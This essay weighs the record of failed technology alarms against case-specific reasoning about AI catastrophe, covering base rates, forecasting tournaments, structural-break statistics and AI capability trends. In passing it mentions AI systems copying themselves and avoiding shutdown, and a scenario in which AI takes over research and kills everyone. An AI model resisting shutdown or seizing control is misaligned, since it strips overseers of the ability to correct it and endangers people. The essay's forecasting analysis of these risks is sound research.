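Nuclear weapons are the clearest case in which experience misled people. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. In 1945 Admiral William Leahy, President Truman's chief of staff, told him that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. His expertise was in chemical reactions, but the bomb released energy by splitting atomic nuclei, so the record of earlier explosives no longer applied. Still, the bomb has not caused the catastrophe that many people feared, so a claim that a technology is new in kind can be right even when the prediction of disaster that comes with it is wrong.

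Horses are another example. In the nineteenth century, new machines mostly gave them more work. Railways needed wagons to carry goods to and from the station, and farmers needed teams to pull their mechanical reapers. By 1915, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. Someone relying on that record would have expected the car and the tractor to create still more work for them. But unlike the earlier machines, cars and tractors did not need animals to pull them, and by 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules were left. Crude self-propelled vehicles had failed to displace the horse for over a century, but that was a poor guide to what better ones would do.

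Other celebrated breakthroughs were less of a break from earlier trends. Grace finds that American cotton production was already growing just as rapidly before Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793, and that people went on using other gins for at least sixty years. Many accounts credit Whitney's machine, which removed seeds from cotton, with transforming the industry. Penicillin did not cause a clear jump in the treatment of syphilis either. Deaths from syphilis in the United States fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use, and it seems to have been little more effective than its predecessor when patients completed the treatment. Its main advantage was being much less unpleasant to take.

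These cases suggest that an innovation's reputation is a weak guide to its novelty. Developments that people had suggested were jumps often turned out to be smooth progress, and the researchers found many jumps where they had not been looking. Grace's impression is that whether an innovation sounded important and whether it caused a jump "weren't very closely connected, nor entirely disconnected."

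### What a claim of novelty is worth as evidence

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, provides a measure of how weak that guide is. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

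Suppose that 10 of 100 technologies are new in a way that affects the outcome, and that people announce "this time is different" for 90 percent of those 10 and 90 percent of the rest. They will be right about 9 technologies and wrong about 81, so an optimist can truthfully say that nine in ten such claims were false. But the claims don't change the probability that a technology is relevantly new. It is 10 percent among all 100 technologies, among the 90 that people called different, and among the 10 that they didn't.

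So even if most past claims of novelty were wrong, a new claim is evidence against novelty only if people are more likely to make such claims when nothing is new than when something is. The table shows how the probability of novelty changes under different hypothetical rates, starting from 10 percent in each case.

| Claim made when novelty is real | Claim made when it is not | Likelihood ratio | Probability of novelty after the claim |
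|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 10% |
| 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 50% | 90% | 0.56 | 6% |

The last row would be realistic if truly new dangers usually surprised people, while familiar ones drew constant warnings. Grace's impression of a loose connection fits the middle row slightly better, although she compared reputations with measured jumps and didn't test warnings.

Examining the technology itself can move the probability much further. Engineers might check whether a new feature changes the process that leads to disaster, as removing a car's brakes does. If they find such a change in 8 of the 10 relevantly new technologies and mistakenly report a change in 9 of the other 90, the likelihood ratio is 8, and a technology they flag has an 8/17 (47 percent) chance of being relevantly new.

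The optimist's observation therefore discredits the bare assertion that AI is different, but its features still have to be examined. The record also helps set the starting figure, which would be lower than 10 percent if relevant novelty were rarer. Repeating that AI is unprecedented barely raises that figure.

### What a list of failed alarms can show

Optimists often point to a particular alarm that proved false. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) compares the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would bring mass famine. The article also gives separate reasons for doubting Yudkowsky, such as that the real world is much harder to master than chess. The comparison with Ehrlich adds little to those reasons unless the two men's arguments share a flaw.

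The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander criticizes the use of such examples in his "coffeepocalypse" essay on Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to a claim on social media that AI would be safe because people once feared coffee and coffee proved safe. He compares this to arguing that AI must be a fish because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish.

Alexander tries several ways to rescue the argument. One failed alarm could show that alarms are sometimes wrong, but hardly anyone disputes that. A long list of them might support a rule that people worry too much, but there is also a long list of dangers people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions that led to the First World War. To justify the rule, someone would have to show that false alarms outnumber neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has done so or could.

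Alexander also points out that someone who sets out to find failed alarms will find them whether they are common or rare, so their examples are weak evidence of how often alarms fail. A random sample would be better evidence, though he thinks a single case from it would still count for little compared with what we know directly about a danger. He applies the same standard to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had found this a useful warning against being sure that superintelligence is impossible, but he concedes that it has much the same form as the argument about coffee.

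Even deciding which warnings were wrong can be difficult. Kings feared that coffee houses would lead to revolution, and Alexander notes that people did organize in them before the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. The blogger algon33 argues in *the doomers were right* that critics of books and other innovations correctly predicted losses, such as the decline of reciting poetry, and that later generations judged those losses worth accepting.

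Some of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point, and one commenter at Astral Codex Ten proposed instead that threats promoted by people who profit from being believed usually come to nothing. The profit motive is a good reason to distrust a salesman. But he would give the same warning whether or not the threat was real, so his warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and is not evidence that the threat is false.

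A stronger reply narrows the reference class to experts' long-range predictions of catastrophe. Alexander had cited the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as disasters that people predicted. The commenter imagined someone objecting that nobody predicted them far enough in advance. If long-range predictions of catastrophe almost always fail, a list of those failures is more relevant to AI than a story about coffee.

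This reply still needs a fair count of successes and failures. Climate scientists, for example, correctly predicted decades ago that the world would keep warming, though they were not predicting human extinction. If a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to count it. Successful warnings can also look like failures afterwards. Other commenters noted that people now mock the warnings about the ozone layer and the Y2K computer bug, although governments and companies spent heavily to fix both problems. Y2K is a mixed example, because one commenter had expected serious damage at the many small businesses he believed had done nothing, but little occurred.

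*Memetic Judo #1*, an essay by a writer who takes AI risk seriously, accepts the record of failed doomsday predictions as a valid but weak reason for doubt. According to the essay, people who know nothing else about the subject can reasonably rely on that record, but they then have a responsibility to examine the specific evidence about AI.

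## Base rates against case-specific reasoning

Most people in the AI debate know both the record of past alarms and something about how AI systems work, and they have to decide how far that technical knowledge should change a forecast that starts from the record. Psychologists use "the outside view" for forecasting from the outcomes of similar past cases, and "the inside view" for forecasting from the details and causal workings of the case at hand.

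Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that people take the inside view too readily because they "have a strong tendency to consider problems as unique." Optimists about AI suspect pessimists of this mistake. But Kahneman and Lovallo defined the outside view as a focus on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects." A forecaster has to judge which respects are relevant before she can collect any statistics, so the outside view still has the reference class problem.

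### The curriculum project

Their main example was one of Kahneman's own projects. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces the 1993 account. In 1976 Kahneman was working with a team on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision-making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how long they would need to finish a complete draft. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months.

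He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development how similar teams had fared from the same stage onwards. The expert said that about 40 percent had given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He could think of no advantage this team had over the others, and thought its resources were slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

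Kahneman adds in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that the expert, Seymour Fox, had written down an optimistic estimate like everyone else's. Fox knew the history of the other teams but hadn't connected it with his own team's prospects until Kahneman asked. The team had extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the later ones. Nobody could have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic tangles that followed. The other teams had met unforeseen troubles too, so their completion times included such delays without anyone having to list them.

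An optimist can apply this to AI. An argument that AI will lead to human extinction may leave out obstacles nobody has thought of, whereas the history of feared technologies includes whatever unforeseen obstacles prevented disaster. The same reasoning can also support pessimism, because plans, including those for keeping AI under control, tend to go wrong in ways their makers didn't expect.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. He also advises forecasters to start from a base rate and adjust it for what they know about the case. To guess the height of a woman in New York, for example, you would start from the average for women in the city, then guess higher if you learned that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. On this advice, an optimist and a pessimist could start from the same base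 rate and disagree only about how far to adjust it for AI's features.

### How well the outside view performs

Construction projects provide some of the best evidence. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies why large projects miss their targets, developed a procedure called reference class forecasting. A planner collects data on similar finished projects, measures how far their costs differed from the forecasts, and adjusts the new project's budget accordingly. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) draws on 70 years of data on transport projects. On average, costs exceeded forecasts by about 45 percent for rail projects, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads.

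The first project to use the method was a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated the cost at £320 million, including a 25 percent allowance for surprises. Analysts used the record of similar projects, rather than predictions of what would go wrong in Edinburgh, to estimate that the promoters would need about £400 million to reduce the risk of an overrun to one in five.

For world events, the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Between 2011 and 2015, his team entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament sponsored by American intelligence agencies. He named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters" and found that they often began with a base rate, then adjusted it for the details of the case. About an hour of training, which included advice on finding comparable cases, improved accuracy by roughly 10 percent. Most of the questions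 concerned events less than a year away that had many precedents, such as elections and border clashes.

A third body of research compares experts with statistical rules. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues combined studies of human health and behaviour in which both had made predictions. The rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and the experts did substantially better in 6 to 16 percent.

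This research supports the optimist less than it may seem to. The formulas used details of each case, such as a patient's test scores, so the studies tested how to combine such details, not whether to use them. They do suggest that an expert who weighs a dozen considerations about AI in her head will probably weigh them badly. But statisticians built those formulas from many cases with known outcomes, and no such cases exist for AI catastrophe.

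The planning research has a similar limit. Flyvbjerg compared hundreds of forecasts with their results and found that planners err in a consistent direction. Nobody has a comparable set of detailed arguments that humans will go extinct, with known outcomes, so we can't measure how much such arguments overstate the risk.

### Meehl's broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl spent much of his career defending formulas against expert judgement, but he also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. If you know he broke his leg this morning, you should expect him to stay at home. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data.

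However, people who are free to overrule a formula do so too often. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'" (quoted in CogSci Summaries). When clinicians departed from the formula, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

This can happen even to someone who notices real and relevant facts. If the formula is right on 90 percent of evenings, the odds that it is wrong tonight are 1 to 9. A fact justifies betting against it only if that fact is more than nine times as common on evenings when the formula is wrong as on evenings when it is right. A broken leg easily meets that test. Suppose instead that the professor has a headache, and that headaches are twice as common on evenings when he unexpectedly stays home. The odds rise to 2 to 9, an 18 percent chance that he stays home, so an expert who sees the headache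 and predicts that he will stay home will be wrong more than four times in five.

The expert's mistake is to discard the forecast for a reason that justifies only a small adjustment. The headache does matter, and a forecaster who gives probabilities can lower the 90 percent to 82. Likewise, a forecaster who believes that AI's features are relevant can adjust the base rate rather than keep it unchanged or discard it.

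### Are AI's features a broken leg?

The broken leg is a legitimate exception because we know how it keeps a person at home, its effect is strong enough to override the formula's prediction, and we could have listed it as an exception before seeing tonight's forecast. The last condition matters because anyone who dislikes a forecast can, if they look long enough, find something unusual about the case to justify rejecting it.

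An exception can meet one condition and fail another. The investors of 1987 knew how foreign money could push up share prices, but they overestimated the effect.

AI's three features best meet the test of having been recognized in advance. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He wrote this decades before anyone could build such a machine, so he can hardly have invented the problem to explain away the safe record of later technologies. An optimist may answer that Good was already thinking about AI. The evidence would be stronger if someone had first listed the features that would exempt any technology from the usual base rate, and then found that AI had them.

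The mechanism is less certain. Pessimists have an account of why an AI system could be hard to stop, but they also need to show that people would fail to stop it at every stage, and nobody has observed the whole route from AI to catastrophe.

Strength is the hardest condition to assess. Suppose the record justifies a 1 percent chance of catastrophe. If AI's combination of features were three times as common among technologies that end in catastrophe as among the rest, the chance would rise to about 3 percent, and if it were ten times as common, to about 9 percent. Catastrophe would be more likely than not only if the combination were more than 99 times as common. Nobody can count these frequencies, so forecasters have to estimate them from the mechanism.

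The features therefore give a forecaster good reason to adjust the base rate, by an amount that depends on how convincing she finds the mechanism. Calling them a broken leg means claiming that they overwhelm the base rate, which takes much stronger evidence than showing that they are new and relevant. But even a small adjustment can matter a great deal. If the probability of human extinction or permanent loss of control rises from 1 to 9 percent, it becomes nine times as likely, even though a yes-or-no forecast would still be no.

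### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the limits of the homework experiments

The dispute about AI and the outside view predates today's chatbots. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson used the long history of growth to predict what a future leap in technology might look like. He divided that history into periods, each with its own growth rate. The figures below are the ones Yudkowsky quotes.

| Period | Start | Doubling time |
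|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years (brain size) |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years (population) |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 |

Hanson extrapolated to a next period in which the economy would double every one to two weeks. In each past period, up to today's industrial one, the economy grew about 60 to 270 times as fast as in the period before. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives roughly three weeks to three months, so the answer depends on how one extends the trend. Either way, Hanson used the outside view and arrived at an enormous break with the present, so an optimist who wants AI to be a normal technology can take little comfort from his result.

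He also warned his readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next transition as an exception. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as taw went further and proposed dismissing the idea of an intelligence explosion outright. He argued that it belonged to the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, none of which had come true.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, argued that people defend arguments from historical base rates by citing experiments that do not support them. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline but finished 1 day before it. They said they had usually finished earlier essays 1 day before the deadline too. In another, people who made specific plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were asked only for a date expected to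 finish 4 days before. Both groups finished about 3 days before.

He accepted that the students would have made better predictions by asking only when they finished last time. The next essay was about as similar to their past essays as those were to each other, and similar causes were at work each time. He compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel already sampled many times. In terms of de Finetti's theorem, the essays are close to exchangeable. A handful of transitions, from the first animal brains to the steam engine, are much less alike, and he saw no reason to think that self-improving AI would come from the same barrel.

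Yudkowsky also made the complaint about "reference class tennis". If he had to choose a class for self-improving AI, he would group it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, both of which changed how complex things come to exist. Hanson could choose the invention of agriculture, and taw could choose the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel. Whatever happened, one of them could say afterwards that he had chosen the right class. Yudkowsky preferred to reason about causes and accept that this would yield only weak and vague predictions.

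Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw inside and outside views as the ends of a continuum. People move towards the inside end as they rely less on easily observed features that have proved useful and more on theoretical concepts and long chains of inference. He therefore asked what the descriptions "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out, and how well other people had done when relying on those concepts. Yudkowsky granted that Hanson did not usually try to halt debate, but maintained that the 2008 post had made further argument look like showing off.

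Another commenter defended Hanson by distinguishing between refusing to hear an argument and listening while predicting that it will be weak because arguments of that form usually are. Yudkowsky had treated the two as the same. The second is reasonable, and optimists should use the record of failed alarms this way. Yudkowsky's criticism still limits how well that record can support such a prediction. Fifty feared technologies are a larger sample than Hanson's few transitions, but they include both bicycles and bombs, and they resemble each other far less than one student's essays do.

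### Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the term

By 2021 people were using the term "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, had once urged people to use the outside view more, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he recommended that they stop using the term. He had heard people apply it to extrapolating a trend, deferring to a crowd, averaging several methods, correcting for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class.

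Kokotajlo worried that other habits called "the outside view" gain credibility from experiments that never tested them. The evidence from planning supports counting the outcomes of many similar cases, but it doesn't support dismissing AI catastrophe because it sounds too strange to be true. He did not object to any of these methods, including distrust of strange ideas, as long as people said which one they were using. He also wanted to distinguish analogies from reference classes, because an analogy may rest on few cases and loose similarities.

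Among the optimists' arguments, Freitas-Groff's estimates from past inventions are reference class forecasting, though they rely on a rough count of cases. Comparing Yudkowsky to Paul Ehrlich is an analogy. The remark that people have always predicted the end of the world may be either, depending on whether the speaker has a list of such predictions and knows how complete it is.

Kokotajlo opened with someone's claim that forecasters must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI race past human ability. He thought this was exactly backwards, since the outside view would work much better if many such events had already happened. His point is a good objection to treating a lack of precedents as a reason to use base rates. It doesn't make the inside view reliable, though, because forecasters also lack the past cases that could have tested their causal theories.

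Reviewers of the post later criticized the proposal. One called it too absolute, because people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and nobody bans those. He said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved his predictions. Another agreed that the label made Hanson's argument from growth seem stronger than it was, but wanted to keep a distinction between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. Kokotajlo conceded that a milder version would be sensible, but stood by his original. He doubted that anyone had good evidence that the things people call the outside view share a feature that makes them reliable.

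### Forecasts of extinction

People skilled with base rates and people who know AI in detail might settle the question by discussing it at length. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried this in 2022 with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the tournament ran from June to October and brought superforecasters together with specialists in threats to humanity. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters, worked first alone, then in teams within their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at another team's forecasts. The organizers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

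*The Extinction Tournament*, an article on Astral Codex Ten, describes a forecasting tournament that estimated the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent, about eight times as high. The organizers had hoped for a consensus, but months of discussion and cash prizes failed to produce one.

The superforecasters, who gave the lower figure, have the best forecasting records, which favors the optimists. They earned those records, however, on short-term questions, where precedents are plentiful. Staying close to a base rate works well on such questions but would mislead them if AI really were an exception. The experts' judgment is also open to doubt, because people who already worry about AI may be more likely to study its risks.

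In 2024 the Institute published a second attempt, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Half of the 22 participants were concerned about AI and half were sceptical, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. By the end, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12 percent. Neither group had moved far towards the other.

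The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The organizers calculated that learning the answer should, on average, close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups. The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a broader set of harms. The median sceptic gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 percent. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harms could happen.

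### Recent accuracy on AI progress

The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 short-term tournament questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the scores that AI systems later achieved on three standard tests.

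| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (comprehension of long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The experts gave each result two to three and a half times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. This is modest evidence in favour of the experts' understanding of AI progress. Scores on such tests tend to rise together, so the three results count for less than three independent successes would. In 2026 the Institute reported a similar error by its newer panel of AI experts, whose typical forecasts had substantially underestimated AI systems' progress on benchmarks.

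In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed inside-view scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, kill everyone. When they later graded its early predictions, they concluded that the scenario had moved too fast. Real progress was slower than the scenario but faster than a panel had expected. This does not cleanly test the inside view against the outside view, because the panel's members were free to reason about causes and the scenario drew on trends.

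Neither result shows how accurate forecasts of catastrophe are. The tests measure what AI systems can do, but a catastrophe would also require the systems to act against human interests and people to fail to stop them. Two forecasters could predict the same test scores until 2030 and still give probabilities of extinction that differ by a factor of a hundred. The graded part of *AI 2027* likewise covers the early stages of its scenario, before the two endings diverge.

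With faster progress, AI could combine agency, self-copying and superhuman ability sooner. A forecaster who expects that combination to end badly should move some probability to earlier years, and may also raise the total probability of a bad outcome if people will have less time to prepare. A forecaster who expects people to keep control of very capable systems has less reason to change the estimate, unless it relied on people having that time to prepare.

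## Structural breaks: when the process behind the data changes

A forecaster who adjusts a base rate for the case at hand still assumes that the conditions that produced the past data hold. A structural break is a change in the process that generates the data, after which earlier frequencies may mislead. Pessimists can argue that AI brings such a break. But people also see breaks where there are none, so economists have developed tests for them.

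### A break or a bad year?

Suppose the insurer with 10,000 young drivers and a 9 percent claim rate receives 950 claims next year instead of the expected 900. If nothing has changed and the drivers crash independently of one another, the yearly count has a standard deviation of about 29, so the insurer will receive 950 or more claims about one year in 25. It has probably just had a bad year. But chance alone could hardly produce 1,200 claims, which is more than ten standard deviations above the average.

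Even 1,200 claims don't necessarily mean a break. An icy winter makes many drivers crash in the same weeks, and icy winters have always been part of the process that produces claims. But the process itself may have changed, for example because young drivers have started texting at the wheel. The claim rate would fall back to 9 percent after an icy winter but stay near 12 percent if texting was the cause. The first year's total is the same in both cases, so the insurer has to wait for more data or find out how the crashes happened.

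### Testing for a break

In 1960 the economist Gregory Chow published what became the standard test for a break at a known date. Say a new law lowered the driving age in a certain month, and the insurer has 100 months of claim rates. It fits one model to all the months and adds up the squared errors, which gives S. It then fits the same model separately to the months before and after the law, which gives S₁ and S₂. Two separate fits always have errors at least as small as one, so the insurer needs to know whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. With *n* observations and *k* coefficients, the test statistic is

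F = [(S − S₁ − S₂)/k] / [(S₁ + S₂)/(n − 2k)].

If the model is a simple average, *k* is 1. Suppose S is 106 and S₁ and S₂ sum to 100. Then F is 6/(100/98), or about 5.9. Without a break, F would exceed 3.9 only one time in twenty, so the insurer concludes that the claim rate changed.

This works only if the insurer chose the date before looking at the data. If it tries every month and keeps the one with the largest F, it will often find a value above 3.9 even when nothing has changed. In 1993 Donald Andrews calculated how large that maximum has to be to count as evidence of a break. The threshold is about 8.7 for one coefficient and a search that leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the sample. A value of 5.9 is therefore good evidence of a break only if the insurer chose the date because of the law, rather than by searching. Anyone who picks out the month when a chart of AI progress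 seems to bend is also searching for a date, so they need a higher threshold too.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method in 1998 to series with several breaks. For each possible number of breaks, they find the dates that leave the smallest total squared error, then test whether one more break would improve the fit by more than chance would. They also calculate a confidence interval for each date.

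All these methods need data from both sides of a break. Andrews's search leaves out the ends of the sample because a model fitted to a few points is unreliable. The tests therefore work worst on recent breaks, such as the change a forecaster suspects AI may have made to the risk of catastrophe last year.

### When people change their behaviour

Many breaks happen because people respond to the pattern that a forecaster relies on. Robert Lucas made this argument about economic policy in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. For years, higher inflation had gone along with lower unemployment, and some governments hoped to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. But once workers and firms expected the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappeared. The old relationship had depended on expectations that the policy changed.

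The same point applies to the argument from history. Past technologies may have turned out well partly because frightened people took precautions, as Mueller partly believes. If so, and if people stop taking precautions because of that good record, the record is no longer a guide to what happens next.

A process can change without ruining forecasts of it. Michael Clements and David Hendry concluded in the late 1990s that economic forecasts fail mainly because of shifts in the mean. Suppose a country's unemployment rate averages 4 percent and moves halfway back to that average each year. If the average jumps to 8 percent and the forecaster doesn't notice, she will see 8 percent, predict 6, and be 2 points too low year after year. If the average stays at 4 and only the speed of return changes, her errors will fall on both sides and roughly cancel. A forecaster who repeats last year's figure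 recovers from the jump after one bad year, provided that year is survivable.

### American mortgages before 2008

US lenders, investors and regulators used statistical models to predict how many mortgage borrowers would default, using facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. From the late 1990s, lenders increasingly sold their subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) to investors who saw only those reported facts.

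Uday Rajan, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig examined such loans from 1997 to 2006 in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). A loan officer whose bank keeps the loan has reason to care whether the applicant is about to lose his job. If the bank will sell the loan to investors who never learn about the job, the officer has little reason to care. So as banks sold more loans, the borrowers they approved became riskier than earlier borrowers who looked identical on paper. A default model fitted to the years when banks sold few loans predicted too few defaults in the years when they sold many, and it did worst for borrowers whose unreported facts mattered most. In de Finetti's terms, a loan from 2006 was no longer exchangeable with a loan from 1998 that had the same score.

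House prices were the other part of the failure. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi et al., 2008) describes a 2005 report in which Lehman Brothers analysts estimated that subprime loans would lose about 17 percent if house prices fell by 5 percent a year for three years. The analysts gave that scenario a probability of only 5 percent. National prices then fell by between a fifth and a third, depending on the index. On this account, much of the disaster came from an outcome that analysts had considered and thought unlikely, so it resembles the icy winter more than the phones.

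The two explanations are compatible, and Frame, Gerardi and Willen found both problems in the stress test that a federal regulator applied to the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The regulator never updated the model's coefficients while the rule was in force, and the fall in house prices it assumed was too mild. Default models could draw on far more cases than any list of feared technologies contains, but a large sample does not keep a model accurate when lenders change how they choose borrowers.

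### How long a break can stay hidden

Mortgage defaults were so common that the error was plain within a few years. A break takes much longer to detect when the data are rare disasters. Suppose an activity has a 1 percent chance of disaster per trial, and 10 disasters occur in the first 1,000 trials. Then something raises the chance to 5 percent. The probability that the next 20 trials all go well is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent. If they do, an analyst who pools all 1,020 trials will lower her estimate from 1 percent to 0.98 percent, although the risk is now five times as high.

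A forecaster who counts only trials after the suspected break needs 59 in a row without a catastrophe to reject a rate of 5 percent per trial at the 95 percent level, since 0.95^58 is 0.051 and 0.95^59 is 0.048. The rule of three gives a similar figure of 60. If each trial is a year, she has to wait 59 years. Even if the risk were 5 percent a year, there would be an 81 percent chance of no catastrophe in the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

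Confirming a break that did happen is no quicker. A disaster is five times as likely at the higher rate, but a trial without one is slightly more likely at the lower rate. An analyst who updates on every trial therefore needs more than 70 trials on average before the evidence favours the higher rate by 20 to 1. By then she will have seen three or four disasters, which is impossible if the disaster is human extinction.

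### The long record of economic growth

The best case that even very long records can break comes from economic history, in the shifts from hunting to farming to industry. In a 2000 paper, Hanson modelled world output as a sum of exponential curves, each of which starts small but grows so much faster than the one before that it eventually dominates. Someone in 1700 who forecast from more than six thousand years of farming would have missed the faster growth that came with industry.

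David Roodman explained the same history without any breaks. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he fitted one equation to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Apart from random shocks, it has the form

dY/dt = aY^(1 + b),

where *Y* is output. If *b* is above zero, a larger economy grows at a faster rate, for instance because it supports more people who have useful ideas. With *b* at 0.5, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before. So if one doubling takes 20 years, all later doublings, infinitely many of them, would fit into the following 48. Roodman's median date for output to become infinite was 2047. He did not take this literally, and growth in recent decades has been slower than his model implies. Since no economy can be infinite, the equation has to fail at some point, which would itself be a break.

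Ben Garfinkel criticized both the data and the inference in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of ancient populations and incomes are largely guesswork, and a curve fitted to them may partly reproduce the assumptions behind those guesses. The statistical results also depend heavily on the Industrial Revolution. Without the modern centuries, he found little reliable evidence that growth sped up steadily as the economy expanded, so the data can't be used to distinguish Roodman's smooth acceleration from one or two jumps. More output was also supposed to lead to more people and therefore more ideas, but that link weakened once richer families began having fewer children.

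Garfinkel accepts that growth became much faster with industry, so there is at least one enormous break that he does not dispute. That break shows that a long record can stop being a reliable guide, but it is not enough to predict when the next break will come. It also did not end in a catastrophe.

### Has AI progress changed pace?

AI's own record is much shorter but better measured. The research institute Epoch AI combines scores on many tests into a single Capabilities Index. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 points at which the highest score rose. It then fitted two straight lines to those points, trying 5,000 dates for the bend between them and leaving out dates near either end. The squared errors were smallest with the bend at April 8, 2024. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 a year afterwards.

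Epoch AI compared the bent line with a straight one using the standard measures AIC and BIC rather than Andrews's thresholds. Both measures reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Both favoured the bent line, BIC by about 6 to 1. When the researchers resampled the record-setting points 2,000 times, the bent line scored better on BIC in about 80 percent of the samples. The 90 percent interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The pace probably increased, but the amount and the date are uncertain. The researchers left smooth exponential growth out of the comparison, so the result cannot distinguish a break from gradual acceleration. Roodman's equation creates the same ambiguity for economic growth.

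Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits eight curves to four measures of AI capability and checks how well each curve predicted later data. On three measures, the best predictions came from fitting one line to ordinary models and another to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well. The fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at a programming task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it includes only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so companies can train models on them directly.

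Reasoning models are a possible cause of the break, which makes it more believable. Another Epoch AI analysis starts the faster trend in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning model. That is a few weeks after the interval around the April date ends. The mismatch may come from the method, because the April analysis required the two trend lines to meet, and a sudden jump in September could have pulled the estimated bend earlier.

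METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR calculated how many days this horizon takes to double, using three starting dates for the models and two versions of its task set.

| Models released since | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
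| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

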